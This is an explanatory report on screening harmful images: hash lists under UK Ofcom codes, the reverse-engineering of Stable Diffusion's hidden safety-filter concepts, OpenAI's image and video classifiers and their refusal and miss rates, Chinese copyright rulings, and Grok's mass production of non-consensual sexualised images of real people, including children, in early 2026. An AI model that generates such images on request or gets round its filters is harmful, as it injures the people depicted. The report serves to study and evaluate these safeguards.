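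A person need not review even the first match with an unverified hash. The draft gives human review as one way to determine whether a picture is intimate if the provider does not use automated technology to do so. A classifier could therefore assess the first match, and the provider could remove later copies automatically. A classifier can often recognise nudity, but it is no better than a person at judging consent from a picture.

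People also measure how well the system works, which requires a different selection of matches. For example, a hypothetical service might have 1,000 matches a month. Of these, 900 have hashes very close to a listed one, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 100 are near the threshold, and 40% of those are wrong, so the service has 49 wrong matches in total.

Reviewing only the 100 near the threshold would find 40 of the 49 errors with a tenth of the work. This would be a good way to protect users, and under ICU C9 providers should likewise prioritise matches that are more likely to be wrong. But 40% of the reviewed matches would be false positives, compared with 4.9% of all matches. A provider that used this sample for its six-monthly check could greatly overestimate the technology's false positive rate and lower the threshold unnecessarily.

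A random sample avoids that error. If a provider reviews 300 randomly chosen matches and finds none wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all its matches are wrong. ICU C9 also requires providers to record the number of reviews, the proportion of matches they represent and the number of false positives. The code does not require providers to publish these figures, so outsiders may not be able to compare companies.

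Missed images are harder to count. The draft recommends reviewing content that the technology did not detect, drawing on user reports, complaints and stratified samples, which take a set number of items from each of several groups. Random sampling alone would find few missed images. If 1 in 100,000 unmatched uploads is a listed image that the system missed, about 90% of random samples of 10,000 uploads would contain none.

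The draft counts something as a false negative only if the technology was meant to detect it under its current settings. An unlisted image would not normally count, so a provider could report high recall while many such images remained on its service.

### Which generative AI services it covers

ICU C14 applies only to user-to-user services, which DSIT defines as services where one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared there. It also covers only content that users communicate publicly. It therefore does not cover every AI image generator, although its reference to images that users have "generated, uploaded or shared" might suggest that it does. The definitions produce roughly the following results.

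| Service | Does ICU C14 apply? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that shows a picture only to the user who requested it | No |
| An image generator with a public gallery | Yes, if it is at high risk and has over 700,000 monthly UK users, or is a large service at medium risk |
| A social network with a built-in image generator | On the same conditions, for pictures posted publicly |
| A pornography site where users publish AI-generated pictures | Yes, at any size, if it is at high risk |
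| A generator whose users share pictures only in small private groups | Probably not, because the pictures are not public |

Whether content is public depends on how many people can see it, whether access is restricted and how easily users can forward it. A large open channel in a messaging app could therefore be public even though the app also carries private conversations.

A chatbot that includes a search engine may fall under a separate code. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* contains a parallel measure, ICS C8, on matches in search results. DSIT says this measure applies to large general search services however they assess their own risk. It covers pictures the service finds on the web rather than those it creates.

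Under ICU C14, providers of services in scope should analyse new content, including content that a user is still trying to generate, before other UK users can encounter it or as soon as practicable afterwards. As with child abuse images, however, hash matching can stop further copies of a listed deepfake but not a newly generated version of it.

The check could do more when someone uploads a photograph that is on the hash list and asks the generator to alter it. The measure does not clearly cover uploads that only the user can see, because they are not public. If this reading is right, the measure does not apply where hash matching would most help an AI image service. The UK has other rules for that problem, including a ban on making or supplying tools that create intimate images.

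### Enforcement and the changes of autumn 2026

ICU C14 came into force on 30 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom had begun to assess how services were preparing for it, with a focus on pornography and instant messaging. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 services it considered high risk. Several were adopting StopNCII, and several others had blocked UK visitors. Ofcom had also begun investigating the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. A company that breaches its duties can be fined up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

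Success is harder to measure when sites block UK visitors. A block stops people in the UK from seeing the images unless they disguise their location, but a British victim's picture may remain available to everyone else.

On 16 November the government laid a larger set of changes before Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the statement by the minister responsible for online safety, describes amendments to four codes and an entirely new code on detection technology. They include:

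- hash matching for known child abuse images on pornography services that carry users' content;
- hash matching for illegal terrorist material;
- technology to detect child abuse images that nobody has identified before;
- bans for users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

None of these changes is in force yet. Either House of Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects them to take effect in February 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending detection technology to other harms.

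The measure on unidentified images requires something like a classifier, because no hash list can detect them. According to Martin, it applies to large platforms and covers only content that users share publicly. Ofcom judged the available tools separately for each type of content, and dropped a related plan for automatic detection of fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images.

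Ofcom also has a stronger power, not yet used, to issue a technology notice ordering a particular company to use an accredited detection tool. The notice can cover private messages for child abuse images, but only public material for terrorist content. To be accredited, a tool must meet accuracy standards set by the government, which came into force in September 2026. Martin reported in November that Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any tool.

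The government's publicity describes the November changes more strongly than the minister's statement does. The culture department's news release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (DCMS, 2026) says that platforms "will also have to" use hash matching against terrorist material, although the codes remain recommendations. It also says that a platform can remove a match without anyone seeing it first. That may often be true, but the existing measures require people to review an appropriate share of the matches.

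### Terrorist footage and the GIFCT database

Terrorist content is harder to define than child abuse images. Under UK law it includes material that amounts to an offence of encouraging terrorism, spreading terrorist publications, providing terrorist training or supporting a banned organisation. An execution video has the same hash whether it is posted as propaganda, included in a news report or kept in an investigator's archive as evidence of a war crime.

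The best-known shared list of terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Member companies add hashes of images and videos they have judged to be terrorist content, and label each one by type. Their own moderators make these judgements, rather than outside specialists like those at the IWF. By 2020 the database had more than 300,000 hashes.

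GIFCT originally limited the database to groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. This gave members a common standard, but it left out many violent groups and individuals, especially on the far right. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT began to accept attackers' own footage of such incidents. In 2021 it announced that it would also include material such as attackers' manifestos. Each expansion covers more propaganda, but also more documents that journalists and researchers have reason to quote or show.

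Human rights groups object that automated removal destroys evidence of abuses, particularly from wars in which the perpetrators or witnesses posted the only footage. If a platform blocks a video during upload, an archive may never get to save it. Critics add that outsiders can't inspect the shared database, so someone who loses a video can't tell whether an entry in it was responsible. One company's misjudgement can also affect users of all the others.

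GIFCT replies that a match does not oblige a member to remove anything, because each company applies its own rules. This is a good answer where moderators review the match and its context. It is less convincing for a small company, which may accept another member's judgement because it has too few moderators to make its own. The UK measure could put more companies in that position.

Human review can still help more with terrorist content than with intimate images. A moderator who sees an execution video in a news broadcast can recognise the reporter's commentary and the broadcaster's name, and leave the report online. A moderator reviewing an intimate photograph would need to know whether the person in it had agreed to its publication, and usually nothing on the page can prove that.

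## Prompt and picture checks in image and video generators

Hash lists can't recognise new pictures, so an image generator also needs a check that can judge them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public on 22 August 2022, came with an early and very simple one. The developers added the check to the code only three days before the release, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

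### Seventeen hidden concepts

The check used a library of reference vectors. It relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The developers ran 17 words or phrases for prohibited content through CLIP and stored the resulting vectors. Each time Stable Diffusion finished a picture, the software converted that too and measured its cosine similarity to every stored vector:

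cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold. If a picture's score exceeded any of them, the user got a black image.

CLIP's vectors contain many numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a picture becomes (1, 2, 2) and a stored concept is (2, 1, 2). The products of the matching numbers add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. If the threshold for that concept is 0.90, the user sees the picture.

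The software also stored three "special care" concepts. It did not block a picture just for being close to one of these, but it lowered the thresholds for the other 17 concepts. If the threshold in the example fell to 0.85, the software would block the same picture.

The developers published the vectors without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP and compared the resulting vectors with the published ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, while the special care concepts described children. No concept covered violence or gore. The check let violent pictures through even when they showed children, because the special care rule only made the check stricter for sexual content.

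The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues accepted that the point was valid but thought the secrecy did more harm. Someone building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion, for example, could not learn from any documentation that the check ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a check for it.

The vectors also produced odd false positives. The check blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, because CLIP places pictures of him near the stored concept "NSFW" (not safe for work). It blocked none when the researchers changed the name to Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz, or asked for "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could be between about 30% and 75%, but the difference is still large. Probably nobody intended it. Entries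 in a vector library match whatever the underlying model has learned to associate with them, so their matches are harder to predict than those of a keyword.

Such an error is at least easy to trace, because the researchers published a tool that shows which concept a picture matched. An operator could raise the threshold for that concept alone, but the filter would then miss some nudity.

### Checks that apply a written policy

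OpenAI's system for GPT-4o's image generation, released in March 2025, has more layers and a different kind of library. The chat model can refuse to call the image tool. If it calls the tool, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can stop the generation. OpenAI then checks the finished picture with classifiers for child abuse images and with a "reasoning monitor", a model that takes in text and pictures and is trained to reason about content policies. OpenAI's launch post, which Diffus' *OpenAI's GPT Image 1* reproduces, describes a reasoning model that works directly from human-written safety rules.

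A written rule can account for context more easily than a concept vector can. OpenAI's policy allows hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral setting, but a stored vector for "swastika" would be about equally close to a propaganda poster and an illustration for a history lesson.

OpenAI checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier for abuse images that are not on any list. Another classifier sorts uploaded pictures into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. When the system launched, users could not edit photorealistic pictures of children, and OpenAI tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On nearly 4,000 test images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children and 78% of the adults. It detected a person in 99% of the pictures that showed one, so it must have labelled nearly all the missed adults, about a fifth of the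 adults in the set, as children. In the live service, each such mistake would stop someone from editing a picture of an adult.

When the classifier labelled an image as a photorealistic child, it was right 80% of the time, but the test set contained more children than adults. If 100 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs of people showed a child, the classifier would catch 97 of them and flag about 180 adults, so it would be right only about 35% of the time when it labelled someone a child. OpenAI may still have chosen sensibly, since a wrongly refused edit does much less harm than a sexualised picture of a child.

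Video needs further checks because prohibited material may be in the sound or in only part of the clip. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that check the prompt, frames from the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* mentions "multiple video frames" without giving a number. The number could matter because, if a service checked one frame per second, a prohibited shot lasting half a second would fall between checked frames half the time.

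OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to videos in Sora's public feed and to users who might be under 18. Stricter thresholds make sense for the feed because a borderline video there reaches many people who didn't ask for it.

At launch, Sora 2 did not generate videos of public figures from text and blocked real people unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness. GPT-4o's rules were looser. OpenAI had tried to block all public figures in its earlier DALL·E image generators, but GPT-4o could depict adult public figures unless they joined an opt-out list, a small library of people who have asked not to be depicted. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by the person who led model behaviour at OpenAI, describes a general move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas".

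OpenAI's newest system card, for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, continues the move towards written policies. In April, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 described classifiers as the first check on a request. By September, OpenAI was using a language model for that first check, comparing the request with its policies.

### Unsafe pictures shown and permitted requests refused

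OpenAI tested the GPT-4o system on three sets of prompts, and the results differ too much for any one of them to represent the system's error rate. The first set was the outside testers' hostile conversations, and the second was thousands of conversations that OpenAI generated automatically from its own policies. The third was text prompts meant to reflect real use, with examples from the different safety categories. The table gives the scores as errors.

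| Test set | Unsafe output, external blocks only | Unsafe output, with the chat model's refusals | Permitted requests refused, external blocks only | Permitted requests refused, with the chat model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The full system refused 14.4% of the permitted requests in the first set and 0.7% in the third, with the same model and checks. Permitted requests from people testing the limits tend to resemble prohibited ones, while most realistic requests do not. The chat model's refusals therefore seemed to block many permitted requests on the hostile sets, but they changed little in either direction on realistic prompts.

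OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from across its safety categories. Most people who ask for a birthday card or a logo make requests outside those categories, so the 6.8% does not measure how often ordinary pictures were unsafe.

For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of hostile prompts and ran them through a version of the video model trained to comply with every request. It graded the resulting videos and then tested whether its checks blocked the right ones.

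| Category | Unsafe videos let through | Permitted videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm row has the fewest misses and the most wrong blocks, which looks like the result of a cautious threshold. For sexual content, both errors were lower when a video used someone's likeness. Changing the threshold alone would normally reduce one error and increase the other, so the additional classifiers that OpenAI describes for videos of real people may explain the improvement.

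These figures cover only the checks on finished videos. In ordinary use, a prompt check comes first, so fewer unsafe videos get through and more permitted requests fail.

The card for Images 2.0 gives the best public evidence on how a prompt check and a picture check work together. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, generated 3,112 images and had a model grade each one ten times. The consensus of those grades was that 685 images broke the rules. The picture check caught 87.3% of these, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%, which left 27 undetected.

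If the two checks' errors had been independent, they would have missed about 20:

685 × (1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) ≈ 20.

The actual figure is fairly close to what would be expected if the two checks missed independently. In the slower "thinking" mode it is closer still, with 58 misses against an expected 56 or so. OpenAI's text monitors for cybersecurity overlap much more. A likely reason for the difference is that an image generator's two checks examine different things, the prompt and the picture, and a harmlessly worded prompt can still produce a recognisably prohibited picture.

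In thinking mode, the picture check caught only 76.9% of prohibited images, and the two checks together caught 87.5%. The mode was still no less safe than the standard mode, because about 0.8% to 0.9% of the images in each were prohibited and undetected. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the standard mode. The prohibited images that remained were presumably harder to recognise.

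One weakness of the test is that it used another model to classify pictures as prohibited. If that model misses the same prohibited pictures as the checks do, those pictures are left out of the count of 685, and the measured recall is too high.

OpenAI reported the newer system's results by category. The figures below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two models in the release. The last column is calculated from them, assuming every block was correct.

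| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |

The perfect score for extremism is based on very few prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 39, and even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The score for wrongdoing is lower, perhaps because a picture of a forged document or a diagram for a crime can look ordinary.

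The same card puts Images 2.0's overall rate of unsafe pictures shown at 1.64%, nearly double the 0.87% calculated from the April figures. OpenAI changed its evaluation between the two cards, so the increase, like any comparison of headline figures from different cards, is weak evidence about safety. Even within the September test, no reduction in the rate of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

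Neither of the 2026 cards reports how many permitted requests the system refuses, which is a step back from the 2025 cards. The April card counts a prompt as having a "safe output" if the picture was harmless or if a check caught it, so a system that blocked every request would score 100%.

### The Ultraman standard

OpenAI itself writes the policies that its monitors apply and decides how many errors are acceptable, but a Chinese court has set a standard for pictures of copyrighted characters. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ruled against the operator of an image service that produced pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese television series. It may have been the first court anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

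The operator of the website, which the published judgment calls "Tab", passed its users' requests to another company's system and had not trained a model itself. The court still treated it as a provider under the Interim Measures of 2023, so a company that uses another company's model still has a duty to prevent illegal output.

After it was sued, the operator began to block the word "Ultraman" and any term containing it. But users could still generate the character by typing related words such as "Tiga", the name of one version of the hero, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*. The court ordered the operator to take technical measures to stop users from generating infringing pictures.

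Lawyers describe the required standard slightly differently. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* reports that normal use of prompts related to Ultraman must not produce pictures substantially similar to the protected works. In KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the standard applies to any Ultraman-related prompt. The difference matters because a provider can test for normal use but can hardly guarantee that no determined user will ever produce such a picture.

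On either account, the court judged the filter by the resulting pictures, whereas China's national standard is based on the number of keywords. HFG also concludes that users must still be able to use the prompt words normally. If so, besides being too narrow, a blanket ban on the word "Ultraman" would be too broad, because it would block a request for a poster about the history of Japanese television.

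A library of reference vectors could work better than keywords, because the provider could compare every output with stored vectors of the official pictures, whatever the user had typed. But substantial similarity is a legal judgement about the original features of a work, and a cosine of 0.89 is not enough to establish it. A generic superhero in a silver suit might have a vector close to Ultraman's, and a picture from a licensed advertisement would too.

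The rights holder asked for RMB 300,000 and received 10,000, partly because the operator had tried to block the character and only paying members could generate the pictures. The court found the operator at fault for lacking a complaints channel, a warning to users about copyright and labels on its pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from training data, because the operator had not trained any model. Ghosh (2024), in *Ultrainfringing*, quotes the court's view that providers should take "reasonable, affordable precautions". He asks how much filtering a court can require and what triggers the duty to filter, and the judgment leaves both questions largely open.

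### Later cases and Sora 2

Chinese courts have since distinguished between services that generate a character themselves and platforms where users supply what is needed to generate it. In a second Ultraman case, users uploaded pictures of the hero to a platform in Hangzhou and trained LoRA models, small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular subject or style. The appeal court confirmed in December 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement. According to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026), the platform had to delete the pictures and the add-ons, take effective preventive measures and pay RMB 30,000.

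According to Hogan Lovells, the courts expected more of this platform because an Ultraman add-on produces an accurate Ultraman every time, while an ordinary generator's output is fairly unpredictable. The platform should therefore have foreseen the infringement. CMS reports in *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* that the same courts favoured leniency towards training and strictness towards outputs. Most of the legal pressure therefore falls on the output filter.

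In November 2025, a district court in Shanghai held a user liable over an add-on for Medusa, a character from an animated series, but found that the platform had met its duty of care, Ma and colleagues write. A filter's failure to block a character is therefore not automatically evidence that the platform was at fault, at least where a user supplied the add-on.

OpenAI initially required copyright owners to opt out if they wanted their characters excluded from Sora 2. Within days of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for real people. An opt-out filter needs a library covering only the characters whose owners have objected, while an opt-in filter needs one covering every protected character, including those of small publishers that are unaware of Sora. OpenAI's error figures for Sora 2 have no category for characters,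 so outsiders can't tell from them how well either version worked.

In the United States, film studios want a court to order a filter that blocks their characters. Disney and Universal (2025) sued the image generator Midjourney, saying it had refused to adopt technological measures that other AI services already use. Midjourney blocks adult content and gore, and the studios argue that it could block their characters too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Midjourney's existing blocks show that filtering is possible, but the studios probably understate the difficulty. A classifier can learn to recognise gore, but the same picture of Darth Vader may be lawful or unlawful depending on whether its use is licensed or fair.

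That case has not yet produced a standard. Midjourney asked the court to make the studios disclose every prompt they had tried while preparing the complaint. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the judge did not require them to disclose prompts that failed to produce material for the complaint. Without those prompts, nobody can calculate how often Midjourney produces a protected character when asked. The parties were still exchanging evidence in late September 2026, when a judge approved a procedure for handing over training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in May a judge refused to dismiss the studios' claims in a similar case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo.

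A test from October 2026 suggests that filters still fail to block some protected characters. VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI systems for copyright problems and so has an interest in finding them, tested 15 generators. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026) reports that every one produced a protected character at least once when the prompt did not name it. One failure in thousands of prompts would be enough to count. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably after the studios sent legal demands.

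## Grok and the sexualised images of early 2026

Screening an image generator involves more checks when the user starts from a photograph of a real person. On 29 December 2025 the social network X released a feature for altering such photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The feature ran on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users replied to someone's picture with a short request, such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", both quoted in a news report on LexisNexis. Grok's account then posted the result publicly. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

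Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Some of the women pictured were well-known influencers, musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

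### Estimates of scale

Nobody outside the company has a full count of the sexualised images, but *The New York Times*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and AI Forensics each made an estimate. The CCDH, a British non-profit, drew a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. AI Forensics studied an earlier week, and Computer Weekly reports its work.

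| Estimate | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | One AI model found the images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting of images of men, women and children | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
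| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | Share showing people in "minimal attire" | 53%, of which 81% showed women |

The two larger totals are closer when both are limited to women. The *Times* counted only images of women, and CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million. The agreement matters because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

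CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With a count that small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For the total of three million sexualised images, sampling error is only about 30,000 either way, so the estimate depends far more on the definition of "sexualised". CCDH counted a picture if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition includes many pictures without nudity. It would also include pictures of invented people and edits that users requested of their own photographs, so three million is not a count of victims.

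The IWF also said that Grok had produced non-consensual sexualised images of adults and children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

### What X changed

X first responded publicly with a warning to users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. X made changes to the product later.

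| Date | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (9 January in some reports) | Only paying users could have Grok's account on X create images | The same requests, from anyone who paid |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Sexual images in the separate Grok app and website |

The payment rule greatly reduced the number of images, but it isn't a check on content. The content rule came on 14 January, 16 days after the feature was introduced.

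Reports differ on where the new block applied. Conger and colleagues quote X as saying that it covered everyone who used Grok's account. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a promise to stop undressing real people in images in jurisdictions where that is illegal. X may have had one rule for the public account and another, which varied by country, for its other image tools.

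A week later, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put real women into other close-fitting clothes. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. In June, *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions circulated openly. Clubic also reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing filing.

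X and xAI did not answer the *Times*'s questions. In mid-January X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

### Where a check could have worked

Hash lists could match almost nothing, because the uploaded photographs were usually ordinary and lawful, and every edited image was new. Databases such as StopNCII could only stop further copies of an image.

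A prompt check as simple as a keyword list could have stopped some of the requests, such as "Remove her clothes" attached to a photograph of a person. "Put her in a bikini" is harder to screen because the same words could apply to a cartoon, a shop's mannequin or the user's own holiday picture. To catch such requests, the check has to assess the text together with the photograph, as OpenAI's image system does.

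An output check can detect a real-looking person in very little clothing, but not whether that person consented. A provider can instead refuse every such edit of a real person unless it has proof of consent, which is roughly what OpenAI did with likenesses in Sora 2. X adopted a narrower rule of this kind on 14 January. It wrongly blocks adults who want such edits of their own photographs, but that is a small loss compared with the harm of sexualising people's photographs without their consent.

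For children, the check needs to establish only age, not consent. A classifier with the same 97% recall as OpenAI's upload check would have missed about 700 of the estimated 23,000 images, and it would also have refused many edits of young-looking adults.

The rarity of prohibited material, which ruins the precision of most filters, was no obstacle here. If 65% of the images are sexualised, a mediocre classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of

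0.65 × 0.90 / (0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05) ≈ 97%.

Even without a classifier, an employee who opened twenty of Grok's public images at random would have seen about thirteen sexualised ones. A random sample of 600 would have had a 95% chance of including an image of a child. But checking all 4.4 million images from the nine days by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 170 people working full time.

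Much less is known about the filters Grok had. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also cites two unproven allegations, one from a lawsuit that says xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails" and another that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

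The public behaviour fits either of her explanations, or a third, that checks existed but had no rule against this kind of picture. Grok refused requests for bikinis but accepted requests for similar clothes, which suggests a narrow rule or a short list of words. This behaviour doesn't show which, because a language model applying a written policy against bikinis could behave the same way. The January changes show that X could block a large part of the requests within about two weeks once it decided to.

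### The investigations

Conger and colleagues report that authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by 22 January. The news report on LexisNexis adds that several countries banned Grok. The British case has the fullest public record.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, taken steps to prevent them and removed them quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

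Ofcom's case covers Grok only as part of X. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act regulates a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with other users of the service, if they come from a web search or if they are pornographic, in which case age checks are required. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although that version had fewer restrictions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a wider investigation the same day. It is investigating both X and xAI, and examining whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against making harmful images from personal data.

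Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that by mid-October the regulator had dropped the child-protection part of the investigation for the time being, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. The part on illegal content continues. Ofcom has not yet made a provisional finding, and another update is due before the end of the year.

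The European Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and they were still pending in early December. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between Grok and X, she concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that it is a separate product. Her reading seems right at least for the Grok account that replies to users on X.

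French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

### Laws aimed at the person, the platform and the tool

Most existing rules take effect after someone has made a picture. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in the UK, and on 6 February 2026 it also became an offence to create one or ask for one, including by typing a prompt. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that platforms in the US and the UK must now remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

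The EU has gone further by banning the generating tool itself. An amendment to its AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new bans have applied since 2 December. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, but allows lawful police work and safety testing.

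A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make such material. A general image generator can also be illegal, on two conditions that must both hold:

- its design or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification by the user;
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

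The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, output controls, content classification, filtering and abuse detection. This comes close to a legal duty to screen both prompts and outputs, though providers may choose other measures. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The law sets no recall figure and no limit on how many lawful pictures a provider may refuse, but the word "demonstrably" suggests that providers will need test results. Providers must also allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, so one that ignores published guides to bypassing them, like those for Grok, would be in a weak position.

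Under the preamble, the provider of a system intended for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

The ban would still miss much of what happened on X. It protects the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. Many of the bikini edits of adults would therefore be lawful under this provision, although CCDH included them in its count. The narrow definition keeps virtual fitting rooms for swimwear legal, but a woman whose photo a stranger has edited to show her in a bikini would have to rely on other laws.

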